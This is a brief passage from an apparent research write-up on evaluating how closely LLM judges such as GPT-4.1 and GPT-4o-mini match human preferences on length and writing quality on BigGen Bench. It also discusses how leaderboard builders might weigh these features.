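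Modelling the human side and the model side separately doesn't produce a single ranking. On BigGen Bench, GPT-4.1 was slightly closer to people than GPT-4o-mini on length (−0.39 against −0.43), but GPT-4o-mini was closer on writing quality (−0.02 against −0.10). These differences are small, but larger ones would raise the same problem. Anyone building a leaderboard has to decide how much each feature matters, and a company that summarises legal documents may decide differently from one that runs a storytelling app. The fitted models can still provide an overall figure, such as the share of pairs in a fixed test set on which people and the model would probably choose differently. Developers can then trace those disagreements to the features that caused them.
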